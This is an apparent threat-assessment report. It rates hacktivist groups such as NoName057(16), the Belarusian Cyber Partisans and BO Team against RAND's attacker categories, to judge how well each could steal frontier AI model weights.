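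Ranking attackers by skill avoids some of these problems but creates others. The Defense Science Board's tiers depend on software vulnerabilities, so they don't fit a group like Lapsus$ well, since it relied partly on deceiving employees. The tiers are also awkward to apply when an attacker buys a zero-day instead of finding it. RAND's scale handles that case better, because an expensive zero-day fits within an OC3 budget but not an OC2 one.

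AI may be making skill a less reliable measure of threat. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared a year of real attacks that involved AI with a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The patterns it found cast doubt on the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication, or the number of techniques he uses, is a good guide to the risk he poses. If a model can supply part of the skill, analysts who rate a group on its members' knowledge will tend to rate it too low.

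## The disruption tools that most groups use

Typical hacktivist groups are easier to assess than exceptional ones because they attack often and in public, using the same few tools. Most of their attacks flood a target with traffic, and the rest are mainly break-ins to poorly protected websites and industrial equipment.

### Many attacks, few outages

ENISA collected 4,875 incidents in the EU between July 2024 and June 2025. DDoS attacks made up 76.7% of them, and hacktivists carried out the great majority of those. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA*, only 2% of the DDoS attacks, or about 75 of some 3,700, disrupted a service.

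*Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the agency's next survey, which covers 2025, counts 8,257 incidents. The DDoS share fell to 51.3%, but this doesn't necessarily mean that hacktivists changed their methods. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2026 Separates Volume From Impact* (Hinton, 2026) points out that ENISA had started tracking more kinds of cybercrime, including fraud and data breaches, which lowers the share of everything else. Comparing DDoS attacks with ideological incidents alone, which made up 57.3% of the total, is fairer. If hacktivists launched nearly all the DDoS attacks, those attacks made up a little under 90% of their activity, compared with 91.5% in the earlier survey.

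Hinton's later survey also reports that they have little effect. It quotes ENISA's finding that ideological claims "did not result in large-scale or significant impact", and adds that organisations in critical sectors call DDoS attacks "noise".

The National Cyber Security Centre of Lithuania's *CTAC 2025 Yearly Report* covers Lithuania, Poland, the Czech Republic, Ukraine and the United States. Its analysts tracked 5,418 incidents in 2025, of which 44.4% were DDoS attacks, 40.1% ransomware and 14.9% system compromises. Leaks and defacements together made up less than 1%. These shares include incidents caused by criminals, so the 44.4% isn't comparable with ENISA's 91.5%. They are also approximate, because the analysts elsewhere count 1,701 ransomware attacks, which would be 31% of the total. The analysts don't report how often outages occurred, but they describe most hacktivist operations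 as falling between nuisance DDoS attacks and largely unverified claims of break-ins to industrial systems.

### NoName057(16) and its volunteers

NoName057(16) accounts for much of this activity. The National Cyber Security Centre of Lithuania attributes 1,577 attacks in 2025 to the group, 79% of the attacks by the five most active hacktivist groups. Dark Storm Team came second with 195.

NoName057(16) has been active since March 2022. Volunteers install its DDoSia program, which fetches a list of targets from the group's servers and sends traffic to each target. The organisers do the skilled work, so volunteers need no technical skill. *Pro-Russia hacktivists conduct opportunistic attacks against US and global critical infrastructure*, by the FBI, CISA and NSA, identifies the organisers as staff of a centre set up on behalf of the Kremlin.

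The Lithuanian analysts found that when a country announced support for Ukraine, the group shifted its attacks to that country in less than a day. Someone planning a theft could not switch victims this quickly, because weeks spent learning one company's network are of little use against another's.

Between July 14 and 17, 2025, police in twelve countries acted against the group in Operation Eastwood, which the EU agencies Europol and Eurojust coordinated. The police disrupted more than 100 servers, made two arrests and searched 24 homes. National authorities issued seven arrest warrants, six of them from Germany for people living in Russia. Europol estimated that the group had over 4,000 supporters, and the police warned more than 1,000 of them by message that they could be prosecuted.

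The group survived the operation, and the US agencies still listed it as active in December. Its most important members were in Russia, where police could not arrest them, and servers of this kind are easy to replace. A police raid would do more harm to an intruder hidden in a company's network, because investigators who seize his servers may learn which machines he controls and tell the company.

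### Industrial equipment with weak passwords

Some groups have moved on from floods to attacks on water, food and energy facilities. On December 9, 2025, the US signals intelligence agency, the NSA, issued a joint warning with the FBI, the US cyber defence agency CISA and more than 20 other bodies about such attacks by four pro-Russia hacktivist groups: Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, Z-Pentest, NoName057(16) and Sector16 (NSA, 2025).

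The FBI, CISA and NSA judge these attacks to be less sophisticated and less damaging than those of advanced persistent threats. The groups look for internet-reachable industrial control screens with default, weak or no passwords. They change whatever settings the screen offers and post a recording of themselves doing it. The method is cheap and easy to copy, which helps explain how Sector16, a novice group formed in January 2025, could soon claim its own break-ins.

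The agencies write that the groups "have limited capabilities" and often misunderstand the processes they are trying to disrupt. Their attacks usually leave operators temporarily unable to monitor their equipment, so they have to run it by hand. An unskilled group can still be dangerous to a small water company. Some attacks have caused physical damage, though none had injured anyone by the time of the warning.

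These break-ins also skip most stages of a theft, because the screen the attackers reach is what they want to control. An AI company could leave a machine exposed with a weak password too, but an intruder who found it would normally still be several steps from the weights.

In September 2025 the security company Forescout recorded one such attack on a honeypot, a fake water plant it had built to watch attackers. The pro-Russia group TwoNet believed the plant was real and announced that it had broken in. The intruder got in with a default password, defaced the login page using a flaw published in 2021, and tampered with the controls. About 26 hours passed between the first login and the disruption. According to Forescout, the intruder stayed in the web page that controlled the plant and never tried to take over the computer running it.

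The TwoNet attacker had access to the decoy system for more than a day and apparently did not notice that it was fake. Someone trying to steal model weights would have to recognise which machines matter in an unfamiliar network, and some of those may be decoys too. One incident can't show what every member of TwoNet can do, though, and the attacker may have seen no reason to go further if he thought he had already succeeded.

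### Exaggerated claims

TwoNet may have believed its own announcement, but other groups have made up claims. In 2025, Beregini and Perun Svaroga claimed to have stolen documents from the Lithuanian Military Academy. The National Cyber Security Centre of Lithuania found that the documents came from public archives and dated back to 2022. It also found that some screenshots offered as proof of new break-ins to industrial systems came from earlier events.

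According to the US agencies, some hacktivists break into a device before looking up its owner, and as a result they frequently name the wrong victim by mistake. Groups also repeat one another's posts, so a single doubtful claim can look like several reports.

A planner who takes the claims on a group's channel at face value will therefore overrate the group. The same caution would apply to a hacktivist group's claim that it had a frontier model's weights. A screenshot would prove little, and so would a chat with the model, since anyone with an account can produce one. A sample of the weights would be much better evidence, because the developer could compare it with the original.

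### How quickly volunteers lose interest

Two studies led by Anh Vu at the University of Cambridge measured how unskilled attackers responded to the outbreak of a war. Both tracked defacements and DDoS attacks from two months before the war to four months after it began. The studies took defacement data from five online archives where attackers report their own work to gain a reputation, and DDoS data from a worldwide network of decoy machines that attackers mistake for useful relays.

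Vu, Thomas and colleagues (2022) studied Russia's invasion of Ukraine in *Getting Bored of Cyberwar*. They collected 1.7 million records of DDoS attacks and about 358,000 reports of defacements, of which about 275,000 remained after they removed duplicates and invalid entries. They also interviewed attackers and analysed 441 announcements by the IT Army of Ukraine, a volunteer group that the Ukrainian government had called for and whose Telegram channel attracted more than 200,000 subscribers.

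The share of defacements that hit Russian sites rose from 0.6% the day before the invasion to 14.5% on the day itself. The attackers mostly defaced random sites with Russian or Ukrainian addresses. They seldom defaced the targets that the IT Army promoted, although some of those suffered DDoS attacks. Most attackers had lost interest after a few weeks.

*Yet Another Diminishing Spark* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2025) found a similar pattern after the Hamas attack on Israel of October 7, 2023. In six months, 439 people defaced Israeli sites 1,791 times, while Palestinian sites were defaced 25 times. Attacks on Israeli sites peaked at nearly 140 on October 19. The war's effect on the daily number of attacks was large by the usual statistical convention (0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.14 or more is large). But only about five defacers were still active after three weeks, and war-related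 posts on a big hacking forum dropped from around 270 a day to about 10 within a week.

DDoS attacks followed a less clear pattern. Those on Palestinian targets rose to more than 60 a day in November and subsided after about a month, but Israel was under steady attack both before the war and after it began. The decoys also miss much of the traffic, because they record only attacks that bounce off other machines, not those a botnet sends directly. Neither study covers the established hacktivists who break in and leak documents, and the earlier one left them out deliberately.

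The studies are therefore good evidence about crowds but poor evidence about small committed teams. NoName057(16) shows that a DDoS campaign can last for years if it has permanent organisers to write the software, pay for servers and pick the next target. Without such organisers, a crowd seems unlikely to sustain the several months of work that RAND allows for an OC3 operation.

### The attack on ChatGPT

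In November 2023, ChatGPT suffered intermittent outages. OpenAI reported abnormal traffic consistent with a DDoS attack, and the group Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility. This was alarming to anyone who judges attackers by the fame of their victims, because a hacktivist group had apparently interrupted the best-known AI service in the world.

In October 2024, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing two Sudanese brothers, Ahmed and Alaa Omer, of running Anonymous Sudan. Prosecutors alleged that the group and its customers had used its attack tool for more than 35,000 DDoS attacks in about a year. One attack disrupted a Los Angeles hospital, which had to send incoming emergency patients elsewhere for about eight hours. Prosecutors put the damage to US victims at more than $10 million. The charges concern damage to computers, not theft of data from OpenAI or anyone else.

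A flood of requests uses up the capacity of the machines that run the model, or of the systems in front of them. The machines hold a copy of the weights, but a request only makes them compute with it, so sending more requests doesn't give the attacker permission to read the file.

A DDoS attack could still help a theft slightly by distracting the security staff. The US agencies report that pro-Russia groups have in some cases flooded a network while breaking into its industrial controls. The flood was useful there because it accompanied a break-in, but a flood can just as easily hurt a thief by prompting the company's engineers to check their logs.

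### Where these operations fall on RAND's scale

RAND rates single operations, so the table separates the attacks that a group may carry out. The categories are estimates from the public evidence.

| Operation | People | Time | Money and infrastructure | Likely category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running DDoSia as a volunteer | One, no skill needed | Minutes to set up | The volunteer's own computer | OC1 |
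| Mass defacement with ready-made tools | One, little skill | Hours or days | Very little | OC1 |
| Break-in to an exposed control screen | One or a few, little skill | Hours or days | A briefly rented server | OC1 |
| Building and running a DDoS tool like Anonymous Sudan's | Two alleged operators, one or both able to program | Months | A network of servers; the cost is unclear | OC2 |
| NoName057(16)'s whole campaign | Permanent organisers and thousands of volunteers | Years | More than 100 servers | Above OC2 in resources, no higher than OC2 in demonstrated ability to steal |

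In the table, Anonymous Sudan's activity lasts longer than OC2's several weeks, but the operators spent the extra time repeating one kind of attack, which doesn't put them in a higher category. The damage they allegedly caused doesn't either, because RAND's budget limits apply to what an attacker spends, and a cheap attack on a hospital can do a great deal of harm.

The permanent staff, years of work and large set of servers in the last row look more like OC3 than OC2. But a campaign is a long series of operations, and flooding one council's website takes a tiny part of those resources. NoName057(16) has joined in claiming some intrusions into industrial equipment, but the methods the US agencies describe would not require the experienced professionals of an OC3 team. The organisers may be capable of more than they have shown, particularly with government support.

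### Why a crowd or a botnet is little help to a thief

One objection to counting resources this way is that a scale that ranks attackers by resources should rank these groups highly. If 4,000 supporters each run DDoSia for a month, they contribute 4,000 person-months on paper, a hundred times the roughly 40 person-months of an operation at the top of OC3. A botnet, a network of machines that an attacker controls without their owners' knowledge, can be larger still. The machines are also getting more powerful. *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that DDoS attacks are becoming fewer but more intense because of "super-botnets" and hijacked cloud servers.

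The person-months are misleading because the volunteers' computers do the work. Flooding a site divides easily into thousands of identical tasks, and each extra machine adds traffic even when its owner is away. Most of the work in a theft can't be split up like that, because somebody has to understand the victim's network, decide which account to target next and recognise the right file. A group of 4,000 people who can't do this is no better at it than one such person, and may be worse, since each careless attempt gives the defenders another chance to notice.

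Extra machines can help attackers get in by guessing passwords and disguising where a connection comes from. ENISA listed botnets as the way in for 9.9% of the intrusions in its 2025 survey. Multifactor authentication, however, removes much of the value of a guessed password. Extra machines are much less useful for getting the weights out. A botnet can receive data very quickly, but the victim's outgoing connection, and any limits the victim has put on it, determine how fast terabytes of weights can leave.

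Secrets are also hard to keep in a large group. NoName057(16) recruits through Telegram, and police sent warnings to more than 1,000 of its supporters. Anyone planning a theft among thousands of strangers would have to assume that some of them worked for the police or a security company.

A large following makes it more likely that a group includes a good intruder, or even an employee of an AI company. The IT Army of Ukraine openly sought people with jobs in cybersecurity. Skill and effort are unevenly spread in such movements. Vu and colleagues found that the ten most active defacers carried out 56% of the attacks on Israeli and Palestinian sites. But the planner would then have to rate an operation by that one member and a few trusted partners, because the thousands of other supporters would add almost nothing to it.

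## Hacktivists who stay inside a network

The hacktivists who matter most to an AI company are the few small teams that break into a network and keep their access. In the intrusions that the security company Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median time before discovery was 14 days, according to its *M-Trends 2026* report. A few hacktivist groups claim to have stayed inside a network for months, and one claims nearly a year. The conference paper *The threat is stronger than the execution* (2022) concluded that the vast majority of recent hacktivists were short-lived and failed to cause the damage they promised, but it made an exception for the Belarusian Cyber Partisans.

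### The Belarusian Cyber Partisans

The Cyber Partisans emerged from the mass protests that followed the disputed Belarusian presidential election of August 2020. They want to bring down Alexander Lukashenko's government.

The Belarusian Cyber Partisans reported 15 members in late 2021 and 30 in early 2022, according to Good Authority, a political science site. In early 2024 their spokesperson, Yuliana Shemetovets, spoke of 30 core members and nearly 70 volunteers in The Record's *How the Belarusian Cyber Partisans are fighting a digital war*. All these numbers come from the group itself, and they overstate its hacking strength. Good Authority reports that only a handful of members carried out the intrusions in 2022. Several others did routine tasks such as registering online accounts, and most did other work, such as helping protesters encrypt their messages. Planners should probably assume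 the group has about five hackers.

The group had little money at first. In bne IntelliNews' *Without a free Ukraine there is no chance*, Shemetovets said that no state paid the group. According to an early profile in The Record, cryptocurrency donations paid for expensive servers and new tools. By 2024 donors were giving enough for some core members to leave their jobs and hack full-time, though the total amount donated is unknown.

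In 2021 the group published personal data about officers of the Belarusian security service, the KGB. The head of the KGB acknowledged "hacker attacks on personal data" on state television, though he blamed foreign intelligence services. The group also broke into classified servers at the interior ministry and, in 2022, attacked the state railway, reportedly disrupting Russian military supplies. However, CEPA, a US think tank, wrote that the group had yet to disrupt Russian operations extensively.

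The operation most relevant to stealing model weights targeted Roskomnadzor, Russia's censorship agency. The intruders kept access to its databases for months and leaked two terabytes of data in February 2023, including 1.5 million emails, according to Euromaidan Press' *Inside Belarus’ Cyber Partisans* (2025). A frontier model's weights also take up terabytes, so at least one hacktivist group has apparently taken a comparable amount of data from a government body. Spread over 90 days, two terabytes is about 22 gigabytes a day, which might not be noticed on a large office network, but copying a few very large, closely watched files would be harder to hide.

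The group treats persistence as regular work, which Shemetovets calls "holding the front line." Members keep every access they have, stay hidden and try to gain more privileges. She told The Record that they would probably lose some of those accesses if they took a week off. The group also guards against infiltration, since KGB agents have tried to join by posing as IT experts. Checks on a new member can take up to six months, and Shemetovets herself has no access to the stolen data.

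### Custom malware and public tools

The most detailed technical account is *TTPs of Cyber Partisans activity aimed at espionage and disruption* (2025), by Kaspersky ICS CERT, part of the Moscow-based security company Kaspersky. It describes two programs that the company had not seen before and thinks the group most probably used. Vasilek is a backdoor, a hidden program that lets an intruder control a machine from outside, and it receives commands through a Telegram group chat. It runs only on the computer its makers chose, so an analyst who obtains a copy learns little by running it elsewhere. Pryanik is a wiper, which destroys data at a preset time and can do so again about a month later if nobody removes it.

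The intruders got in by phishing. To move through a network and steal passwords, they relied almost entirely on public tools, mostly unmodified. The software flaw that Pryanik exploits had been in the public catalogue since 2021.

They also made mistakes. They once left traces that let Kaspersky decrypt one of their tools, and another time they failed to encrypt their traffic. Kaspersky traced one probable operator's Telegram account to chats associated with the IT Army of Ukraine. Experienced professionals make such mistakes too, but an AI company's security staff would be looking for these signs.

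The Cyber Partisans have spoken of recruiting an employee to "open the door" to a network. Kaspersky has seen only phishing and suspects the story is a false trail. If it is true, it would worry an AI company more than the group's malware does, because a recruited employee may start out much closer to the model weights.

### The attack on Aeroflot

Computer systems at Russia's largest airline, from email to passenger check-in, failed on July 28, 2025, and the airline cancelled more than 100 flights. The Cyber Partisans claimed the attack together with Silent Crow, a Ukrainian group that first announced itself early that year. It was Silent Crow's third high-profile attack on Russian institutions in 2025, according to *Three major attacks in six months* (Pylypiv, 2025). The group's size is unknown.

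Russian prosecutors confirmed a cyberattack but did not name the attackers, according to The Moscow Times' *Aeroflot Cancels Dozens of Flights After Major Cyberattack* (2025). Aeroflot mentioned only a malfunction. The fullest account is an investigation by the independent Russian outlet The Bell, summarised in Meduza's *How Ukrainian and Belarusian hackers wreaked havoc on Russia’s flagship airline* (2025). The investigation relies on anonymous sources, and The Record said in *Russia’s flagship airline hacked through little-known tech vendor, according to new report* that it could not verify the account.

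Silent Crow claimed to have spent nearly a year in Aeroflot's network, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Major cyberattack on Aeroflot causes chaos at Russian airports* (2025). The Bell's sources say the intruders came in through Bakka Soft, a small contractor that worked on Aeroflot's apps and had remote access to its systems. Defenders noticed and removed them in January 2025, but they returned through the same contractor in May. That account supports only two to three months of continuous access before the attack, plus an earlier stay of unknown length. The claim of nearly a year could still be true if the intruders had another way in that nobody found.

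The hackers published flight records covering more than 30 trips by Aeroflot's chief executive between April 2024 and June 2025, according to The Record's *Hackers leak purported Aeroflot data*. The dates fit a long stay in the network but don't prove one, because a flight database keeps old records and a single copy made in the summer of 2025 would contain all of them.

The groups also claimed to have destroyed about 7,000 physical and virtual servers. No official has confirmed that number, but there is good evidence of serious damage. The Bell reported that the intruders started a process meant to wipe roughly 10,000 workstations. They largely destroyed the central system that checks employees' logins, so check-in computers stopped working. Aeroflot cut the power to entire floors to limit the damage, and for months staff had to assign pilots to flights by hand. Cancellations alone cost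 at least $3.3 million.

The claims about stolen data are the hardest to check. Odessa Journal lists 12 terabytes of databases, 8 of files and 2 of email, for a total of 22. Sending that much would take about 20 days at 100 megabits per second, or two days at ten times that speed, so the intruders had time between May and July. But Meduza puts the published data at a little over three gigabytes, about one part in 7,000 of that total, in addition to screenshots, recordings and internal documents. Roskomnadzor said it had no confirmation of any leak, and the hackers answered by posting the chief executive's flights, according to The Moscow Times' *Hackers Claim to Publish Aeroflot CEO’s Flight History After Cyberattack* (2025). They probably did take data, but how much is unproven. At least one of their claims was wrong. They said they had compromised the airline's Sabre system, but a correction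 in UNITED24 Media's *Russian Airline Hit by IT Outage, Pro-Ukraine Hackers Take Credit* (2025) quotes Sabre's statement that Aeroflot does not use it.

### Head Mare, Twelve and BO Team

Kaspersky also tracks several pro-Ukrainian groups that break into Russian companies. On its research site Securelist, it describes attacks from September 2024 by Head Mare, a group that first appeared in 2023. Head Mare used a backdoor and control servers that Kaspersky had previously seen only in attacks by another group, Twelve. Kaspersky assumes the two groups work together.

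Head Mare uses similar kinds of tools to the Cyber Partisans. Kaspersky lists 17 publicly available tools, including leaked ransomware, along with one backdoor of the group's own and some scripts. The attackers got in through phishing, contractors' accounts and flaws that had been public since 2021 and 2023. They then copied files and encrypted what was left. The copying script took documents, pictures and email, and skipped any file larger than a gigabyte. The limit would be trivial to change, but it suggests that the group was after paperwork. The number of intruders and the length of their stay are unknown.

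A third group, BO Team, attacked 20 organisations in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Record's *Pro-Ukraine BO Team and Head Mare hackers appear to team up*. It has moved from destroying data towards quieter espionage, and has previously worked with Ukrainian military intelligence. Kaspersky found control systems belonging to BO Team and Head Mare on the same compromised machine, and suggests that Head Mare may break in and then let BO Team take over. If so, an analyst who counts only one group's members will underestimate the operation.

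Beleii, writing in *From cyberespionage to ideologically motivated attacks* for the Russian security company Positive Technologies, says that some hacktivists came close to the level of advanced persistent threats in 2025. The survey includes political hacktivists only if they had carried out sophisticated attacks, caused major damage, had links to pro-state groups or acted in a state's interests. The survey is therefore evidence that capable groups exist, but not that they are common.

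### The Russian firms behind the evidence

Much of what outsiders know about these groups comes from Russian security companies, whose country is at war with the side the hackers support. These companies also have commercial interests. Kaspersky was one of Aeroflot's largest security contractors, alongside Solar, BI.ZONE and Bastion. Bastion had dealt with the January break-in at Bakka Soft. Response teams from several of the airline's contractors wrote the technical report on the July attack, in which they blamed missing two-factor authentication and Bakka Soft's remote access.

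A contractor in this position may want the attackers to look formidable, because that excuses its failure and helps sell its products. It may just as easily want to stress the customer's mistakes. The Cyber Partisans made a similar accusation in The Record's *Belarusian hackers taunt Kaspersky over report detailing their attacks*, saying that many of their victims had used Kaspersky's products.

The technical findings deserve more trust than the general judgements. Kaspersky published digital fingerprints of the malware it found, so other researchers can look for the same files. The group also admitted using wipers and said it was not surprised that Kaspersky knew some of its techniques. Since the group and Kaspersky are hostile to each other, the points they agree on are probably true.

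### Turning the evidence into a category

Outsiders can only estimate the resources behind these operations. A reasonable method is to check first whether the smallest effort that fits the evidence exceeds OC2, and then whether the largest plausible effort exceeds OC3. If "several" means four, as before, the limit is about one person-month for OC2 and 40 person-months for OC3.

In the Roskomnadzor case, "a handful" of hackers could mean three to five, and "months" could mean three to six. The total effort would then range from just over two person-months (three people working quarter-time for three months) to 30 (five people working full-time for six months), and both figures fall between the two limits.

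The range for Aeroflot is wider. Four people working quarter-time for two months would put in two person-months. Ten people working full-time for the claimed year would put in 120, three times the OC3 limit. The higher figure is hard to believe, because a hidden backdoor can sit in a network for weeks while its owners do something else. If the same ten people worked quarter-time, they would put in 30.

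BO Team's pace, however, suggests that its effort per target is within OC2. If the group has five full-time hackers, which is only a guess, they work 15 person-months in a quarter, or three-quarters of a person-month for each of 20 targets.

| Operation | People | Time | Person-months | Budget | Infrastructure | Likely category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Partisans at Roskomnadzor | 3 to 5 hackers | 3 to 6 months | 2 to 30 | Unknown; donations | The group's own servers; scale unknown | OC3 |
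| Aeroflot | 4 to 10, assumed; Silent Crow's size is unknown | 2 months supported, 12 claimed | 2 to 120 | Unknown | About two dozen malware tools; servers unknown | OC3 |
| Head Mare with Twelve | Unknown | Unknown | No basis for an estimate | Unknown | Shared control servers, at least one custom backdoor | OC2 or low OC3 |
| Average BO Team attack, early 2026 | 5, assumed | 3 months for 20 targets | 0.75 | Unknown | Custom backdoors, some shared servers | OC2 |

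None of these budgets is public. A team with full-time members would soon exceed the OC2 budget limit if wages count, but the Cyber Partisans may have stayed below it if they don't. The case for OC3 therefore depends on labour and tools, and at the low end of the estimates the operations are only just above OC2.

RAND's feasibility scores provide a rough cross-check. The Aeroflot intruders got in through a supplier and then widened their privileges. Nevo and colleagues score these two steps 2 and 3 for an OC2 attacker, and 4 and 5 for an OC3 attacker. If we take the midpoint of each score's probability band and treat the steps as independent, an OC2 attacker would complete both 15% of the time (0.3 × 0.5) and an OC3 attacker 63% of the time (0.7 × 0.9). An OC3 attempt is therefore about four times as likely to succeed, but this only moderately supports rating the intruders OC3. If OC2 attackers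 make more than four times as many such attempts, a reported success is more likely to be theirs.

### Were the victims easy?

The scores assume a victim at SL1. Aeroflot seems to have fallen short of even that, because some of its servers lacked multifactor authentication, so an OC2 attacker presumably had a better than 15% chance of succeeding there.

Aeroflot spent $10.8 million on security in 2024, but two departments shared responsibility for it, each with its own budget and contractors. According to The Bell's sources, the airline did little to tighten its contractors' access after January. Meduza's *A zoo of IT infrastructure* (2025) quotes the view that finding a flaw in such a patchwork of systems was "only a matter of time and persistence". Some of Head Mare's victims had left a 2021 flaw unpatched. Solar 4RAYS, Solar's investigation team, writes that its cases generally arise because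 attackers got past automated defences or the victim lacked adequate tools.

Weak defences also make it easier to stay inside a network. If nobody reads the logs, staying for three months may take little more skill than staying for three days. The Aeroflot attack is therefore poor evidence that these groups could enter a company with SL3 protections or remain there.

The custom malware is better evidence of skill, because the Cyber Partisans needed programmers to write it, no matter how careless their victims were. Their return to Bakka Soft in May also shows that they would spend months on one target after losing access, which an opportunist would be less likely to do. Allowing for easy victims moves the group's best operations towards the bottom of OC3, but probably not back into OC2.

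### Operations that stay secret

The public record may also make these groups look weaker than they are. RAND warns that detected operations understate what advanced attackers can do. That warning is mainly about states, but it fits the Cyber Partisans too. They sometimes wait a year to disclose an attack in order to hide their methods, and by 2025 they described most of their operations as classified. They have passed stolen data to Ukrainian intelligence, which gives them another reason to keep quiet about access they still have.

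Kaspersky may have seen mainly the group's less careful work. The group told The Record that defenders will inevitably discover some of its tools in "noisy" operations, meaning operations it later made public. Its tools for quiet espionage could be better, and Kaspersky would be less likely to see them because victims who don't notice an intrusion don't call investigators.

The size of the Cyber Partisans limits how much secret operations could raise their placement. Five hackers working full-time on one target for a year would put in 60 person-months, 50% more than the OC3 limit. An operation at the top of OC4 has 1,200 person-months, people from several professions and a state's resources. The Cyber Partisans would lack these unless a government supplied them. Secret operations could plausibly move the group from the bottom of OC3 to the top, or slightly past it, but not to the level of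 a leading intelligence agency.

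## Hacktivists' access to zero-days

As far as outsiders can tell, none of the long intrusions described above required a zero-day. The intruders got in through phishing, contractors and old flaws. An AI company that installs updates promptly and restricts its contractors would block many of these routes, so what a hacktivist group could do to it depends partly on whether the group can get zero-days.

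### Four levels of access

At the lowest level, attackers use known vulnerabilities. Above that, they may find or buy a single zero-day, or hold a steady supply. Nevo and colleagues score these methods as follows.

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known vulnerability with a fix the victim hasn't installed | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Known vulnerability that the vendor hasn't fully fixed | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
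| Individual zero-day, found or bought | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

For an individual zero-day, the scores mean a chance of success of at most 20% for an OC1 operation, 20 to 40% for OC2, 60 to 80% for OC3, and more than 80% for OC4 and OC5. For zero-days at scale, they mean a chance of at most 40% for OC1 through OC3.

Nevo and colleagues give a single score for finding and buying zero-days. Finding one takes skill and time, which some hacktivists have, while buying one takes money and a seller willing to deal with them. A group could therefore be near the top of its category at one and very weak at the other.

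A steady supply of zero-days usually requires a state. RAND cites a Chinese law under which anyone who finds a flaw must tell the government before the vendor, and a US government process for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep secret. These stocks can last for years. An earlier RAND study found that a median of five years passed before an outsider discovered a flaw that an exploit developer already had. Some companies also have a supply, such as the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group, whose clients could break into iPhones for years. No hacktivist group is known to have anything comparable. The experts disagreed particularly about the scores for zero-days at scale, so those scores are among the least certain in the table.

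### Phineas Fisher and Hacking Team

The clearest documented case of a hacktivist finding a zero-day is from 2015, when an intruder using the name Phineas Fisher breached Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software to governments. Fisher copied 400 gigabytes of the company's data, including internal emails and the source code of its main product. Fisher later published an account that Sophos describes as part technical document, part guide for other hackers and part political manifesto.

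According to Fisher, Hacking Team had protected its network well. SecurityWeek reports Fisher saying that an attacker can enter many large companies through machines that criminals have already infected, but that Hacking Team was too small for this. Fisher therefore looked for a new flaw and, after two weeks of work, found one in a device at the edge of the network. In iTnews' *How a lone hacker cracked Hacking Team*, Fisher put the effort at 100 hours.

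A hundred hours is two and a half working weeks, within the several weeks of one person's time that RAND allows for OC2. The figure comes from a manifesto and may be too low, since two full-time weeks on the flaw would have taken 80 hours and left only 20 for everything else. But even 200 hours would be five working weeks, around the upper limit of OC2. On this account, one skilled person found a way into a security-conscious company without exceeding OC2 by much, if at all.

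This agrees with RAND's score for OC2. It doesn't show that most skilled activists could do the same, because those who search for two weeks and find nothing rarely write about it. Fisher also may not have worked alone. *The Hacking Team Hack (2015)*, from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), notes that investigators never established whether the attacker was one person or an organisation. A team would be harder to fit into OC2.

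The flaw may also not have been a zero-day. In 2021 Darren Martyn, a former member of the hacktivist group LulzSec, released an exploit that he believed was the same as Fisher's. Franceschi-Bicchierai reports in *Former LulzSec Hacker Releases VPN Exploit Used to Hack Hacking Team* that Martyn worked it out from Fisher's write-up of a later attack on a bank that used the same product. The exploit depended on an outdated component with a publicly known flaw, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Security researcher releases an exploit for SonicWall VPNs*. If Martyn was right, Fisher found a known flaw that others had overlooked in the product.

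The manufacturer, SonicWall, said that patches it released in 2015 had fixed the flaw, according to Help Net Security's *Actively exploited SonicWall zero-day affects SMA 100 series appliances*. In an account published after the attack, Fisher described the flaw as still unpatched. If the patches came out before the attack, Hacking Team had failed to update its device. If they came out afterwards, no fix was available and the flaw was a zero-day in practice. Either way, Fisher probably needed less skill than it takes to find an entirely new kind of flaw in a heavily studied product such as a web browser.

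### Terabytes without a zero-day

Guacamaya, a hacktivist group that opposes mining and oil companies in Latin America, stole 25 times as much data as Fisher, and did so without a zero-day. In 2022 it took 10 terabytes from the armed forces of five countries, according to AS/COA's *What the Guacamaya Hacks Reveal about Latin American Militaries*. *Guacamaya hacktivists stole sensitive data from Mexico and Latin American countries* (Paganini, 2022) reports that the group claimed six terabytes from Mexico's defence ministry alone.

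Mexico's president confirmed the theft and said the published documents were genuine. The group reportedly used ProxyShell, a set of known flaws in Microsoft software, according to The Record's *Mexican president confirms ‘Guacamaya’ hack targeting regional militaries*.

This choice of method looks sensible given RAND's scores. An OC2 operation has a 60 to 80% chance of success with a flaw the victim hasn't patched, about twice its chance with a zero-day. Public toolkits also let people with very little expertise check a system for many known flaws. A group that can choose among several victims may never need a zero-day, because it can attack whichever one is behind on updates.

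A group that wants one particular company's model can't choose its victim this way. Guacamaya's targets were also poorly defended. In The Record's *Guacamaya leaks spark debate about militarization, spyware, but no accountability*, the Chilean lawyer Maria Paz Canales said the region's militaries had "a huge deficit" in the knowledge needed to protect their systems. Like the Roskomnadzor leak, the case shows that hacktivists can copy terabytes of data, but not that they could copy that much from a company that patches its software and monitors its outgoing traffic.

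But old flaws can still give access to valuable systems at technology companies. *BO Team Exploits Log4Shell in VMware vCenter, Compromises Russian Firm's Code-Signing Server* (The Hacker News, November 2026) reported that BO Team had broken into a Russian software developer through Log4Shell, a flaw that had been public since 2021. The group reached the server that signs the company's programs so that customers' computers can recognise them as genuine. An attacker who controls such a server could hide malware in an update, although nobody has confirmed that BO Team did so. An AI company can therefore be at risk from a supplier's missing patches as well as its own.

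### No confirmed case since 2022

Web and news searches in early December 2026 found no confirmed use of a zero-day by a hacktivist group since 2022. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a Google review of 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, does not mention hacktivists. The researchers attributed at least ten of the zero-days to Chinese espionage groups and nine to groups that were, or probably were, after money. For the first time, they attributed more to companies that sell surveillance tools than to traditional state espionage groups.

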